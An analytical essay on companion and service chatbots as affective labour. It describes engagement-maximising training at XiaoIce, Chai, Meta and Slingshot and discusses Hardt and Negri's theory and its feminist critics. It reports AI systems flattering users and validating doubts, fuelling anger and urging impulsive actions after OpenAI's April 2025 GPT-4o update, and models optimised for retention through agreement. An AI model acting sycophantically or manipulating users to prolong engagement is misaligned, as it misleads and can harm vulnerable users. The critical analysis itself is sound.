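# Companion and Service Chatbots as Affective Labour, and the Manipulation Harms the Concept Predicts

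## How companion and service chatbots are built to please users

Companion chatbots are conversational AI systems sold or used for friendship, romance or emotional support. Service chatbots handle customers' questions about orders, bills and bookings for businesses that want those customers to leave satisfied. Both produce feelings in the people who talk to them, as businesses have long paid workers to do. The political theorists Michael Hardt and Antonio Negri call that work affective labour, meaning labour that produces or manipulates other people's affects (states of body and mind together, such as ease or excitement). Their examples include flight attendants and fast-food workers.

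Is a chatbot that makes people feel cared for doing affective labour, and if so, which harms would follow? Both answers depend on how the chatbot is engineered, because a feeling that a company measures and trains for is different from one that arises by accident.

### Language models and preference training

Most current chatbots run on a language model, a program that computes how likely each possible word (or fragment of a word) is to come next in a text. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers first train the model on enormous quantities of writing, after which it can continue almost any document but has no settled manner towards users. They shape its manner in later steps, which OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes as taking the pre-trained model and fine-tuning it on a broad set of ideal responses (quoted in Willison, 2025).

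Preference training follows. It adjusts the model so that it gives the answers people rate highly or respond to. In the usual arrangement, annotators see two replies to the same conversation and pick the better one, and developers train a separate reward model to predict their choices. Engineers at Meta give a standard version of the formula, as Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe it:

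$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the conversation so far, $y_c$ the reply the annotator chose, $y_r$ the one the annotator rejected, and $r$ the reward model's score. The function $\sigma$ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is about 0.69 when both replies get the same score and drops to about 0.05 when the chosen reply scores three points higher. Training lowers the loss, so the scores come to match people's choices. Developers then adjust the chat model until its replies score higher, or they generate several replies and send only the highest-scoring one.

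The formula does not define what makes a reply better. Annotators could judge accuracy, but Meta's annotators, who were working on characters for social chat, ranked replies by how engaging they were.

### Companion apps, service chatbots and general assistants

Figueroa-Torres (2024), in *The Three Social Dimensions of Chatbot Technology*, distinguishes chatbots by purpose: businesses adopt some to deal with customers, while people turn to others, such as the companion app Replika, for intimacy. The second kind can also be commercial, since companies sell companionship for profit, an arrangement Figueroa-Torres calls "affection as a service".

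Developers offer general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude for almost any task, and some people end up using them for company. Tait (2026), in *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here’s what they said about their partners*, describes a 44-year-old woman in Massachusetts who began in 2023 by asking AI for the calories in her dogs' food and for a little poem. By November 2025 she was in a romantic relationship with a customised version of Claude called Theodore. She had not set out to find a companion, and said that "it just kind of happened."

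Purpose is also hard to infer from what users say about themselves. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI, a platform where people talk to characters that they or other users have made. Only 11.8% picked companionship as their main reason for using it, yet 51.0% used terms such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" when asked to describe their chatbot in their own words. Of the 237 people who shared their chat histories, 92.9% had at least one conversation that the researchers' software classed as companionship. Some of this will be role play, and people who act out a love story don't necessarily want a partner. Still, a count based on stated purpose or type of app would miss a lot of companionship.

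The best available usage figures are consistent with this. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed a census-matched sample of 2,028 UK adults. In the past year, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most of this use involved general assistants such as ChatGPT (68%), and very little involved products designed for companionship (5%). Younger people and heavy users of AI were more likely to report such use. These figures may be somewhat high because everyone in the sample had signed up for a study that involved talking to an AI.

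### How good feeling becomes a design target

A designer who wants a chatbot to please users can start with its persona. The clearest early account is *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018), which describes a companion chatbot that Microsoft launched in China in 2014. The team collected the conversations of millions of people and marked the users who had a "desired" persona, excluding those who swore, bullied or made inappropriate requests. Most users with the desired persona were young women, so the designers made XiaoIce an 18-year-old girl who is reliable, sympathetic, affectionate and funny. In newer systems, a persona is largely text. Meta's engineers put the character's description and instructions before the conversation, so that every reply depends on them, and train the model to follow them. During the project, the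 model's score for following instructions rose from 59.2% to 84.8%.

Memory makes the persona seem to know the user. A language model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next, so products store earlier chats, or notes drawn from them, and insert these into the text the model works from. Zhou and colleagues, who designed XiaoIce, give a sample conversation in which the system brings up a pop singer, then recommends a song and so learns what the user likes. They expect this to bring more engagement later. A warm manner can also make a chatbot seem personalised when it has no memory of the user. In Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial, among participants whose chatbot had no record of past chats, those with a friendlier version rated it as considerably more personalised.

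Companion chatbots also mirror the emotion in a user's message. *Illusions of Intimacy* (Chu, Gerard and colleagues, 2025) measured this mirroring in more than 30,000 screenshots of companion chatbot conversations that users had posted on Reddit in 2022 and 2023. Software scored every message from 0 to 1 on eight emotions. The slope of the chatbot's score against the user's was 0.333 for joy, 0.308 for love, 0.191 for optimism, 0.166 for sadness, 0.113 for anger and 0.068 for surprise. So when a user's message scored 0.3 higher for joy, the reply scored about 0.1 higher on average. Overall, replies expressed more joy and optimism than users' messages did, and less anger and disgust.

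Chu and colleagues also report an average similarity of 0.46 between the emotions in a message and those in the reply. They test that figure against zero, which is a weak test because emotion scores are never negative, so the average similarity could hardly be zero. A better check compared real conversations with randomly matched ones, and the real pairs tracked each other more closely. The slopes are real but moderate, and part of them probably reflects only that replies stay on the subject, since a sensible reply to happy news will contain happy words. People also post their most striking chats, so the sample is not typical. Even with these limits, the chatbots tend to follow the user's mood, most strongly when it is pleasant.

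Preference training can build such habits into a model without anyone specifying them. Kirk and colleagues use the term relationship-seeking for conduct that invites a personal bond: humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, gradual self-disclosure and signs of investment in the user. They gave 100 test prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and had GPT-4.1 grade the replies for relationship-seeking from 1 to 10. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.21).

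They attribute the rise to developers collecting preferences in single, short interactions, where a friendly manner has its greatest advantage. In their own trial, much of that advantage wore off with repeated use. The evidence for the trend comes from one automated grader and cannot show what caused it. Developers may have wanted warmer products for other reasons. But general assistants account for most of the companionship use in the UK survey, so a drift in their manner matters more than any change in the specialist apps.

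### Engagement as the reward

Some developers have gone further and optimised their chatbots to keep users talking. XiaoIce's team measured success in conversation-turns per session (CPS), the average number of exchanges before the user stops. They treated chat as a sequence of decisions and sought the policy, or way of choosing, with the highest expected CPS. At each turn, the system registers the state of the dialogue, selects a skill or a reply, receives a reward based on the user's response and moves to the next state. By 2018 XiaoIce averaged 23 turns a session, and Zhou and colleagues reported that it had attracted over 660 million users since launch.

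A chatbot can prolong a conversation with bland replies such as "I don't understand, what do you mean?" Zhou and colleagues argue that these may add a turn today but drive people away later, so they average CPS over one to six months. They also kept skills that shorten a conversation by getting a task done, on the ground that these build trust. This is a fair answer to the worry about padding, but it doesn't address the worry that a long-term bond could itself be bad for someone, since CPS goes up either way. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (Shum, He and Li, 2018) reports a longest single session in China of 7,151 turns over more than 29 hours and presents long sessions as evidence of XiaoIce's value to users in their daily lives, though a 29-hour conversation could also be evidence that something had gone badly wrong.

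Chai Research, which runs an app where people chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters, turned a similar measure into a training signal. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, define mean conversation length over a set $\mathcal{D}$ of conversations, where $|C|$ is the number of turns in conversation $C$:

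$$\mathrm{MCL}(\mathcal{D}) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{C \in \mathcal{D}} |C|$$

Paying annotators to judge which replies are engaging is slow and expensive, so Chai let its users' behaviour supply the labels. In a conversation with $N$ replies, reply number $i$ gets the label

$$y_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } i \le N-K \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With $K=1$, a reply counts as engaging if the user wrote anything back. With $K=2$, the user had to send two more messages. A small reward model then learns the probability that a reply is engaging, given everything said before it:

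$$R(r_i) = P(y_i = 1 \mid r_i, u_{1:i}, r_{1:i-1})$$

where $u$ stands for the user's messages and $r$ for the chatbot's. When a user writes, the chat model drafts several replies (four, in most of the experiments), and the app sends the one with the highest $R$. The user never sees the other three.

Chai tested this on live users. It compared reward models based on different user behaviours, including whether the user pressed the button for a different reply, and followed new users for thirty days. The changes below are relative to the same chatbot with no reward model.

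| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

In other experiments, conversations became up to 70% longer. The paper is rough, with an "X" in place of some numbers, but the retention figures come from large random groups and have error margins of about 4.5 points, so the effect is hard to dismiss. I would treat conversation length and retention as separate measures, though the company's abstract conflates them.

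 The label that lengthened conversations most did the least to bring people back.

Larger companies have since adopted the approach. Meta refined the characters it offers on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger through 15 versions, and Nie and colleagues state the goal openly as raising engagement. They track its breadth and its depth:

$$\text{breadth} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bar{Y}_i \qquad\qquad \text{depth} = \frac{\sum_i S_i}{\sum_i A_i}$$

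$\bar{Y}_i$ is the share of periods in the test week in which user $i$ engaged, $S_i$ is that user's total engagement, and $A_i$ is 1 if the user engaged and 0 otherwise. Breadth therefore rises when users return more often, and depth rises when active users do more. The main reward came from annotators' rankings. Meta also trained models to predict what users would do, including whether they would continue the conversation within ten minutes of a reply, and used two of these predictions to choose training examples. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch raised engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

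The eighth version's replies beat the previous version's 70.7% of the time on user conversations, according to the reward model, but real users' depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. The engineers had trained the model too hard against an imperfect score, and they now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning. This helps them avoid changes that only appear to increase engagement, but it doesn't test whether a real increase is good for the user.

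Slingshot AI, which makes a mental health support chatbot called Ash, has tried to deal with that problem. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, trained a model to predict 39 things a user might do next, such as voicing an insight, agreeing, complaining or returning within some days. They combine the predictions into one value:

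$$\hat{V}_w(s) = \sum_i w_i\,\sigma(z_i(s))$$

The term $\sigma(z_i(s))$ is the predicted probability of behaviour $i$ at point $s$ in the conversation, and the developers choose each weight $w_i$. In tests with simulated users, rewarding only the user's agreement achieved 95% of the predicted gain in retention from the full mix of 26 signals. The simulated users also wrote shorter messages and showed fewer signs of distress, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to users disclosing less rather than feeling better. They call this pattern sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

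This seems to me the most telling result of the group, even though it comes from simulation.

Agreeableness alone produced nearly all of the predicted return visits, so a developer who watched only retention would have had little reason to look further. There is some reason to trust the simulator, because when both it and live experiments showed a clear change, they agreed on the direction in 86% of cases. Slingshot released a version trained on the balanced mix, and in a live test it raised both retention and markers of therapeutic progress. Zhu and colleagues defend retention as a goal because nobody benefits from a support tool they have stopped using, and because symptom questionnaires are hard to run at scale. Both points are reasonable, but a log of return visits doesn't show whether people came back because the tool helped them or out of habit.

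### Scripted empathy in customer service

Unlike the maker of a companion chatbot, a shop or bank usually wants its customer service chatbot to close an enquiry quickly, so a 23-turn conversation about a missing parcel is a failure. These chatbots try to please customers through scripted empathy, using phrases that acknowledge the customer's frustration before dealing with the enquiry. In older systems, a designer wrote the apology in advance and tied it to a keyword or menu choice. With a language model, the business can begin every conversation with an instruction to acknowledge the customer's feelings before giving the tracking number. The wording then varies from case to case, but the company still decides that the chatbot should sound sorry.

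Many of these businesses do not build their own models. Figueroa-Torres describes smaller firms as intermediary users of systems that large technology companies develop. A service chatbot can therefore get its manner from a general model, including any warmth from preference training, as well as from whatever the business has scripted.

### What longer contact is worth

Subscriptions, advertising and in-app purchases make money from user contact in different ways. A flat subscription brings in the same sum however long the user talks, so the company depends on renewals, and a user who feels attached is more likely to renew. Advertising brings in more money the longer users stay. In-app purchases depend on users wanting more than the free product gives, such as extra messages or a new feature for a favourite character. Irvine and colleagues write that retention is the overall metric companies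 will often aim to optimise, and it serves all three models.

Computing costs, however, give companies a reason to limit use. Every reply uses computing power, and Chai found that doubling the number of draft replies doubled the cost of a conversation. If customers pay a flat fee, the most profitable one would be someone who keeps paying but talks only moderately.

A devoted audience does not guarantee a profit. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports an opening bid of $20 million from Disney and debts of more than $50 million, which the company blamed on high development costs. The company's notice to users, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), cites "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and warns that the company will wind the platform down if no buyer will keep it running. On 4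 November, the court approved the bidding rules, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

### The flattering GPT-4o update

Approval ratings can change a chatbot's behaviour in ways nobody intends, as happened at OpenAI in April 2025. On 25 April the company updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. Users soon complained of flattery. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) also lists "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions" among the effects. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

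OpenAI attributed the problem to the reward. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that it had added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and that its changes weakened the primary reward signal. In a weighted sum like Slingshot's, a new term with a sizeable weight reduces the influence of all the others, including any that penalise flattery. A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means something went wrong, but a thumbs-up is more ambiguous, since people give it to replies that are right and to replies that are pleasant.

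OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. According to DeepLearning.AI's article *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers felt that the model was slightly "off", but they had no explicit instructions to look for sycophancy, and the company went ahead because of favourable results from user trials. Those trials could hardly have caught the fault, because they measured whether users liked the new version, which was what the new signal had trained the model to achieve.

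OpenAI restored the earlier version and, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, promised to refine its training techniques and system prompts (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) to steer the model away from sycophancy, and to build more guardrails for honesty. These promises do not indicate how much flattery remained. More revealingly, OpenAI admitted in a follow-up, quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy*, that people had begun to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" and that the company had not treated this as a primary focus. It said such use would become a more meaningful part of its safety work.

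## What Hardt and Negri mean by affective labour

Michael Hardt, an American literary scholar, and Antonio Negri, an Italian philosopher from the radical left of the 1970s, developed the concept of affective labour in texts about human workers. Hardt's *Affective Labour* (1999) gives the fullest account. He and Negri reworked it in the chapter *Postmodernization, or the Informatization of Production* of their book *Empire* (2000), and gave a shorter definition in the sequel, *Multitude* (2004). The wording differs between these texts, and some of the differences affect whether a chatbot could qualify.

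### Labour power, living labour and fixed capital

Hardt and Negri write in a Marxist tradition that uses "labour" more technically than everyday speech does. Marx separated labour power, a person's capacity to work, from labour, the work itself. A call centre agent sells the use of their labour power for a set number of hours a week, which gives the employer the right to direct them during those hours. The blogger A Very Public Sociologist (2017) puts this power of command at the centre of capitalist exploitation.

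The employer profits when the wage is smaller than the value the work adds. Suppose the agent earns £100 a day, and a day's calls bring in £160 after the company has paid for phones, software and rent. The company keeps £60 after paying the agent, which Marx called surplus value. In his terms, the company exploits the agent even if £100 is a good wage for the job.

Living labour is the activity of people at work. Fixed capital is machines and other lasting means of production, which embody past work that Marx called dead labour. The agent's conversation with a customer is living labour, while the phone system and the program that displays the script are fixed capital. On Marx's account, machines gradually pass their own cost on to the product and add no new value.

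Hardt and Negri stretch the term "living labour". Aufheben (2007), a British communist journal that published a long critique of *Empire* and *Multitude*, quotes their description of it as "the ability to engage the world actively and create social relations". On this reading, a woman who consoles a friend performs living labour, because she is using that ability. Aufheben objects that living labour means work done for capital, which would exclude consoling a friend, and that the term would have no use in a society without capital.

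### Immaterial labour

Affective labour is a kind of immaterial labour, which is work that produces services, knowledge, communication or affect instead of durable goods. Maurizio Lazzarato argued in 1996 that immaterial labour was becoming the dominant form of work. *Affect & Labor* (Altomonte, 2020), a review of the field, reports that he had in mind activities that shape "fashions, tastes, consumer norms" and public opinion. Advertising is one example. Hardt and Negri adopted the idea and gave the production of feelings a much larger place in it.

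An easy objection to the term "immaterial labour" is that all work uses a body. A flight attendant, for example, lifts bags, pushes a trolley and stands for hours. Hardt and Negri accept this, and specify in *Multitude* that only the product is immaterial. Aufheben regards this definition as a dodge, and points out that Hardt and Negri also apply the word to ways of working, such as teamwork in a car factory, where the product is material.

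Hardt sets the concept in a history of the richest economies, in which industry replaced agriculture as the dominant sector, and services and information then replaced industry. He expects the informational economy to reorganise industry along its own lines rather than end it, as industry once did to farming. His main example is Toyota's production system, which sends market information back to the factory so quickly that, in theory, Toyota decides what to make only after customers have decided what to buy.

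Hardt calls this an "impoverished notion of communication, the mere transmission of market data". The engagement training described in the previous section is similar. Chai's system records whether a user wrote back and favours replies that make this more likely, so the user communicates with the company only in the sense that a car buyer communicates with Toyota.

Hardt and Negri's *Empire* names three types of immaterial labour: industrial work transformed by communication technology, as at Toyota; the handling of symbols, from creative problem-solving down to data entry; and affective labour. The later *Multitude* lists two principal forms, intellectual or linguistic work and affective labour, and expects most real jobs to combine them. One of its examples is a legal assistant, who drafts documents and also keeps anxious clients calm.

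### The parts of the definition

In *Multitude*, Hardt and Negri define affective labour as labour that "produces or manipulates affects", as quoted in Very Public Sociologist's *Hardt and Negri on Immaterial Labour* (2017). This definition includes only an activity and its product. The feelings they list there range from ease and well-being to excitement and passion, and they describe the fast-food worker's part as "service with a smile". The earlier texts add two elements, human contact and a wider social result. The table applies all four elements to flight attendants, fast-food workers, and two jobs in health care and entertainment, fields that Hardt mentions.

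| Worker | Activity | Feeling in the other person | Contact | Wider result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight attendant | Serves, reassures, smiles | Ease | Face to face, for hours | Little that outlasts the flight |
| Fast-food worker | Takes an order with a smile | Satisfaction | Face to face, for a minute | Very little |
| Nurse | Treats and comforts | Well-being | Face to face, often by touch | A patient who can go back to family and work |
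| Film actor | Performs for a camera | Excitement or passion | Virtual | An audience with something in common |

The definition does not mention the worker's own feelings. A bored attendant who settles a nervous passenger has done affective labour, and done it well. (Arlie Hochschild's concept of emotional labour, which the next section compares, begins with what the worker feels and shows.)

Hardt also uses "manipulates" for what people do with symbols on a computer, where it plainly means handling or working on something, without the suggestion of trickery it has in ordinary English. So the definition covers a nurse who calms a frightened child as well as a salesman who plays on a customer's loneliness. It doesn't imply that the influence is wrong, so deriving harms from it requires further premises.

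Affective labour produces affects, which Hardt and Negri distinguish from emotions. They treat emotions as mental, whereas affects such as joy and sadness belong equally to body and mind and reveal "the present state of life in the entire organism". Ease on an aeroplane, for instance, includes loosened shoulders, slower breathing and the thought that all is well.

The distinction between affect and emotion may not matter much. Joy and sadness are also standard examples of emotions, and most psychologists would say that emotions involve the body. Altomonte cites Monica Greco and Paul Stenner's argument that the distinction comes more from the boundaries between academic disciplines than from any difference in substance, since work on emotion also connects biology with culture. Kathi Weeks, a political theorist, prefers the word "affect" because it cuts across the division between mind and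 body, but her reason leaves open whether affect and emotion are different things. A user's report of feeling comforted by a chatbot is incomplete evidence about an affect, because the concept also includes the state of the body.

The texts are least consistent about contact. In 1999 Hardt wrote that affective labour requires "(virtual or actual) human contact and proximity". *Empire* keeps contact but replaces proximity with "labor in the bodily mode", a phrase from feminist studies of women's work. The definition in *Multitude* mentions neither. A strict reader can therefore cite the two earlier texts to exclude chatbots, and a more generous one can cite *Multitude* to include them, although its definition still requires the product to come from labour.

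Hardt explains "virtual" contact using the entertainment industry, where the presence of other people is "principally virtual, but not for that reason any less real". A film audience never meets the actor, but an actor did perform. On the most natural reading, virtual contact is contact with real people through a medium, possibly long after they did their part. A looser reading would also count the mere impression that somebody is there. Animation fits even the stricter reading, because a child who cries over a cartoon deer is responding to the work of artists and voice actors, though the child is thinking only of the deer. A companion chatbot easily fits the looser reading, but it would fit the stricter one only if the work of real people reached the user through it.

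Aufheben attributes to Hardt the view that contact may be "automated or virtual" without being any less real. Hardt wrote only "virtual", his example involves people, and his essay does not endorse automated contact. The mistake is understandable, because Aufheben was asking what Hardt's theory implied for a world in which robots had begun to phone customers and answer their calls.

The fourth and most ambitious element is Hardt's claim that affective labour produces "social networks, forms of community, biopower". This fits nursing better than selling hamburgers. Aufheben calls the niceness between cabin crew and passengers an "ephemeral connection founded on money transaction", and notes that passengers turn on the crew as soon as there is a strike. If every case had to produce a community, hamburger sellers and cabin crew, two of Hardt and Negri's best-known examples, would not qualify.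 The claim makes more sense if it is about affective labour across a whole society. On that reading, whether a chatbot's users have formed a community does not settle whether the chatbot performs affective labour.

### Hardt on computers and early AI

Before he turns to affect, Hardt describes the other side of immaterial labour by analogy with a computer. Workers used to learn to act like machines, he argues, and now "we increasingly think like computers". In 1999 he wrote that even the most rudimentary artificial intelligence allows a computer to "expand and perfect its operation based on interaction with its user", an ability he saw as new. *Empire* repeats the sentence almost word for word.

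This is a fair description, a quarter of a century early, of a chatbot whose developers train it on what users do, except that a language model does not rewrite itself as people talk to it. Use does improve the model, but how it does so depends on what the company chooses to reward.

Hardt then limits the computer analogy to one face of immaterial labour. The affective face, he says, "extends beyond the model of intelligence and communication defined by the computer". Companion chatbots now produce feelings in people every day, so this claim would be wrong if a reader in 2026 took it as a prediction that computers never would.

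The context points to a different meaning. Hardt's next sentence explains that affective labour is "better understood" by beginning from feminist analyses of women's work. He is advising theorists where to start. Someone who models a nurse's work as the exchange of information will miss the touching, lifting and sitting up at night, and Hardt thinks that caring labour is "entirely immersed in the corporeal". He says nothing about whether a machine could one day have the same effect on a patient without a body. (Whether having that effect would amount to labour is the subject of a later section.)

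Companion chatbots do not fit Hardt's division of immaterial labour, which puts machines that learn from their users on one side and the production of feeling on the other. In XiaoIce and Chai's app, interaction with users improves the production of feeling itself. Neither *Affective Labour* nor *Empire* considers this combination, so a defender of the concept has to extend it and cannot settle the matter by quoting either text.

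### Biopower from above and from below

Hardt takes the term biopower from the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who used it to include the power of governments to "create, manage, and control populations". A state exercises this power when it records births, vaccinates children or sets the rules for who may settle in the country. Hardt calls this the view from above.

Hardt then looks at the same field from the perspective of the people whose work keeps life going. Parents raise children, nurses and relatives look after the sick, and friends support one another after a death. This work is biopower from below, and it produces what he calls "collective subjectivities, sociality, and society itself", meaning people with shared habits and loyalties who can live together.

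One of Hardt's cases is the Green Revolution, the campaign that brought new crops and farming methods to poorer countries. He draws on ecofeminist writers who argued that such programmes, presented as economic development, damaged the land and women's traditional work of sustaining their families. In this account, companies and planners were managing life from above, in conflict with the women who were reproducing it from below. Hardt also warns that when this literature identifies women with nature, it makes sexual difference look fixed, and that celebrating mothers' work can help confine them to it.

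Using one word for two opposed powers is confusing, and Hardt and Negri later used two. *Refiguring the multitude*, an article in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, explains how they define the terms in *Multitude*. Biopower is now a form of rule that controls the population and also produces and reproduces life, while biopolitics covers the networks of collaboration on which that rule depends.

Power from above and from below are both visible around chatbots. OpenAI could change how ChatGPT spoke to 500 million people a week with a single update, which comes close to power from above even though no state was involved. Users act from below when they swap screenshots of their companions on Reddit and advise one another. Some of the same feelings are involved in both cases, but users do not decide how the chatbot behaves.

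### Exploitation and the chance of liberation

Hardt credits feminists with having recognised the value of caring work long ago. He thinks affective labour now makes profits directly, and in many more sectors than before. Businesses gain from a worker's warmth and from the loyalties and habits it creates. Hardt describes production as "elevated" to the level of human relations, then immediately adds that these relations are "entirely dominated by and internal to capital".

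In *Multitude*, Hardt and Negri also describe selling one's ability to make human relationships as a form of alienation, in which workers come to experience their own activity as foreign and belonging to somebody else. Unlike a packer, who sells strength and attention, a flight attendant sells this ability, which she also uses with her children and friends, and the airline tells her when to use it and on whom.

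The idea assumes a person who has the ability before selling it and still needs it after work. That makes it awkward to apply to a chatbot, and is at least a reason not to assume that the two halves of affective labour always go together. A company can sell the customer's half, the feeling of being attended to, without an employee giving anything up during the conversation.

Hardt and Negri are hopeful about immaterial labour because they think that talking to, advising and caring for people already involves cooperating with them. In an old-fashioned factory, by contrast, the owner brings workers together, assigns their places and supplies the machines. Marx called labour power "variable capital", which Hardt and Negri take to mean a force that only capital can set in motion and make coherent. In immaterial labour, workers would supply the organisation as well as the effort, so the owner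 would become less necessary and people might produce this kind of wealth for themselves. *Empire* concludes that immaterial labour "seems to provide the potential for a kind of spontaneous and elementary communism". Hardt had been more cautious in 1999, when he wrote of autonomous circuits of value "and perhaps" of liberation.

This optimism has a history in Italian Marxism. In the 1960s, Mario Tronti argued that workers' struggles, rather than the development of technology, drive history. Jager and Overwijk (2021) argue in *Measure or Misery* that Hardt and Negri take the faith in workers' productive powers far beyond Tronti, and find the pair's writing still valuable but often "too one-dimensional".

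The argument for liberation is weakest for companion chatbots. Hardt and Negri say that brains and bodies need others in order to produce value, but that "the others they need are not necessarily provided by capital". With a companion app, a company does provide the other, for a subscription. It also keeps the record of the conversation and can withdraw both the chatbot and the record, so the user depends more on the company than a nurse does on a hospital.

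### Breadth, and the view of capital

The most common complaint about the concept is that almost anything counts as affective labour. Altomonte lists studies that apply it to border patrols, fashion models, nightlife and MySpace users, and asks on the critics' behalf what would *not* be work if leisure and consumption are included. Aufheben also argues that there is nothing uniquely social about nursing, because making a pot before factories involved imagination, a shared idea of beauty and a relationship between the potter and the user.

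Altomonte replies that a broad concept connects parts of the economy that otherwise seem unrelated and challenges the narrow view that only some labour is productive. Hardt's own text also contains an answer, since he treats immaterial labour as a component, "larger or smaller", of all work. Feeling may then be a small part of what a customer buys with a pot, a larger part with a flight, and nearly all of it with a subscription to a companion chatbot.

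This supports the definition better than it supports the historical claim that affective labour has become dominant. If every job contains some affect, finding it in many modern jobs does not establish that claim. The editorial *Immaterial and affective labour*, which opened a journal issue on the two concepts, grants that they describe real tendencies but objects that the theory treats particular kinds of work as the "advanced" ones and imposes their features on the rest. For example, a well-paid designer may organise her own day, but a home carer with fifteen minutes for each visit does not. This report is about particular products, so its argument depends little on whether affective labour dominates the world economy.

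Aufheben's other main objection is more fundamental. It accuses Hardt and Negri of believing that feeling and communication are subversive by nature, so that capital endangers itself by using them. Aufheben argues that capital instead takes over human abilities as its own powers, leaving the people who had them with less. A hospital under pressure to save money standardises its nurses' contact with patients until the nurses no longer know their patients. Providing information that neighbours once exchanged in the village square becomes the job of a local help desk, then of a call centre, then of a call centre in a distant country, and finally of a machine.

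Aufheben also cites a case against the idea that cooperation now comes from the workers themselves. Rover reorganised its car plant at Longbridge, near Birmingham, into teams. The workers elected their team leaders, then ignored their orders until the company appointed its own leaders. Workers talked more to their leaders, while the union's shop stewards became less able to move around the plant. A single car factory is little evidence about nursing, but it does show that a company can encourage communication while reducing workers' independence.

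Hardt says plainly that capital dominates these relations, and Aufheben's talk of his "euphoria" is unfair to his more guarded passages. But he does not explain how people would get from domination to autonomy. Aufheben's sequence describes the direction of customer service well. Companies wrote scripts for human agents for decades, so one would expect a service chatbot that apologises on instruction, and there is little sign that the apologies have made the companies easier to escape.

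### Housework and feminist politics

Silvia Federici, a feminist who took part in the 1970s campaigns for wages for housework, argues that the concept "strips the feminist analysis of housework of all its demystifying power" (quoted in Qlipoth, 2010). Feminists had shown that cooking, cleaning and raising children produce labour power, because without them nobody would arrive at work fed and rested. Employers benefit from this work without paying for it. Federici says that Hardt and Negri reduce housework to the production of feelings, and that their best example is women who have to smile at customers.

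Federici also says that Marx ignored this ground of exploitation. Qlipoth disputes this and quotes *Capital*, where Marx calls the maintenance of the working class a necessary condition of capitalism. But Marx is discussing what workers consume in that passage, and he adds that the capitalist may leave their maintenance to the workers' own instincts. He does not ask who does the cooking, so the passage supports Federici's complaint more than Qlipoth's objection.

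Hardt and Negri have a partial reply, and the charge that they forgot about women is too strong. Hardt cites feminist work on care throughout the second half of his essay, warns against romanticising motherhood and insists that caring labour is bodily. Their later book *Commonwealth*, quoted in Goodman's *Gender Work* (2013), describes a "so-called feminization of work", in which tasks long regarded as women's become central to every sector, in different forms in different parts of the world.

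However, acknowledgement doesn't restore the analysis. Federici asks who does the unpaid work, who gains from it and how the wage keeps the arrangement in place, and a definition based on the feeling produced cannot answer these questions. The cultural theorist Angela McRobbie also criticises the invisibility of gender in this literature. Altomonte adds evidence on race and migration. In the United States, women from racial minorities moved from working as servants to working in service jobs, and in both they relieved white women of the dirtier tasks.

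Federici's objection is useful for judging companion chatbots. If care meant producing a sense of well-being, a chatbot that did so would be providing care. But as her examples show, a sick person also needs someone to change the sheets, and even when a chatbot offers sympathy, a person, usually a woman, still has to do that work.

Oksala (2016), in *Affective Labor and Feminist Politics*, accepts that the concept describes contemporary work well but doubts that it helps anyone change that work. Hardt and Negri claim that no value or practice remains outside capitalist production. Oksala finds this claim "politically debilitating", although it seems to unite many struggles against a common opponent. People live by several sets of norms at once. Business norms of growth, efficiency and equal exchange would make no sense of much that people do for their children or friends. To resist the spread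 of business norms, people need to be able to say where other norms apply.

Weeks (2013) argues in *Life within and against work* that critics can no longer rely on the household as a separate sphere from which to resist, because the same care may be unpaid at home and profitable in a nursing agency. This is a problem for the older feminist theories she discusses, which placed resistance in the home. It is less of a problem for Oksala, whose argument needs different standards rather than a separate place. Even if a daughter and a paid carer do the same things for the same old man, it is still reasonable to ask whether the agency's targets should decide how long either of them stays.

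The definition of affective labour classifies reassurance by the feeling it produces, whether it comes from a friend or a chatbot. It therefore does not distinguish comfort meant to make the user feel better from comfort meant to get them to renew a subscription.

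## How emotional labour differs from affective labour

Hardt and Negri's definition leaves out what producing a feeling does to the worker. Hochschild (1983), a sociologist, had started with that effect sixteen years before Hardt's essay. In *The Managed Heart*, she uses "emotional labour" for work in which people must "induce or suppress feeling" to keep up a manner that "produces the proper state of mind in others". She reserves the term for paid work and calls the same effort in private life "emotion work".

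### Learning to feel at Delta

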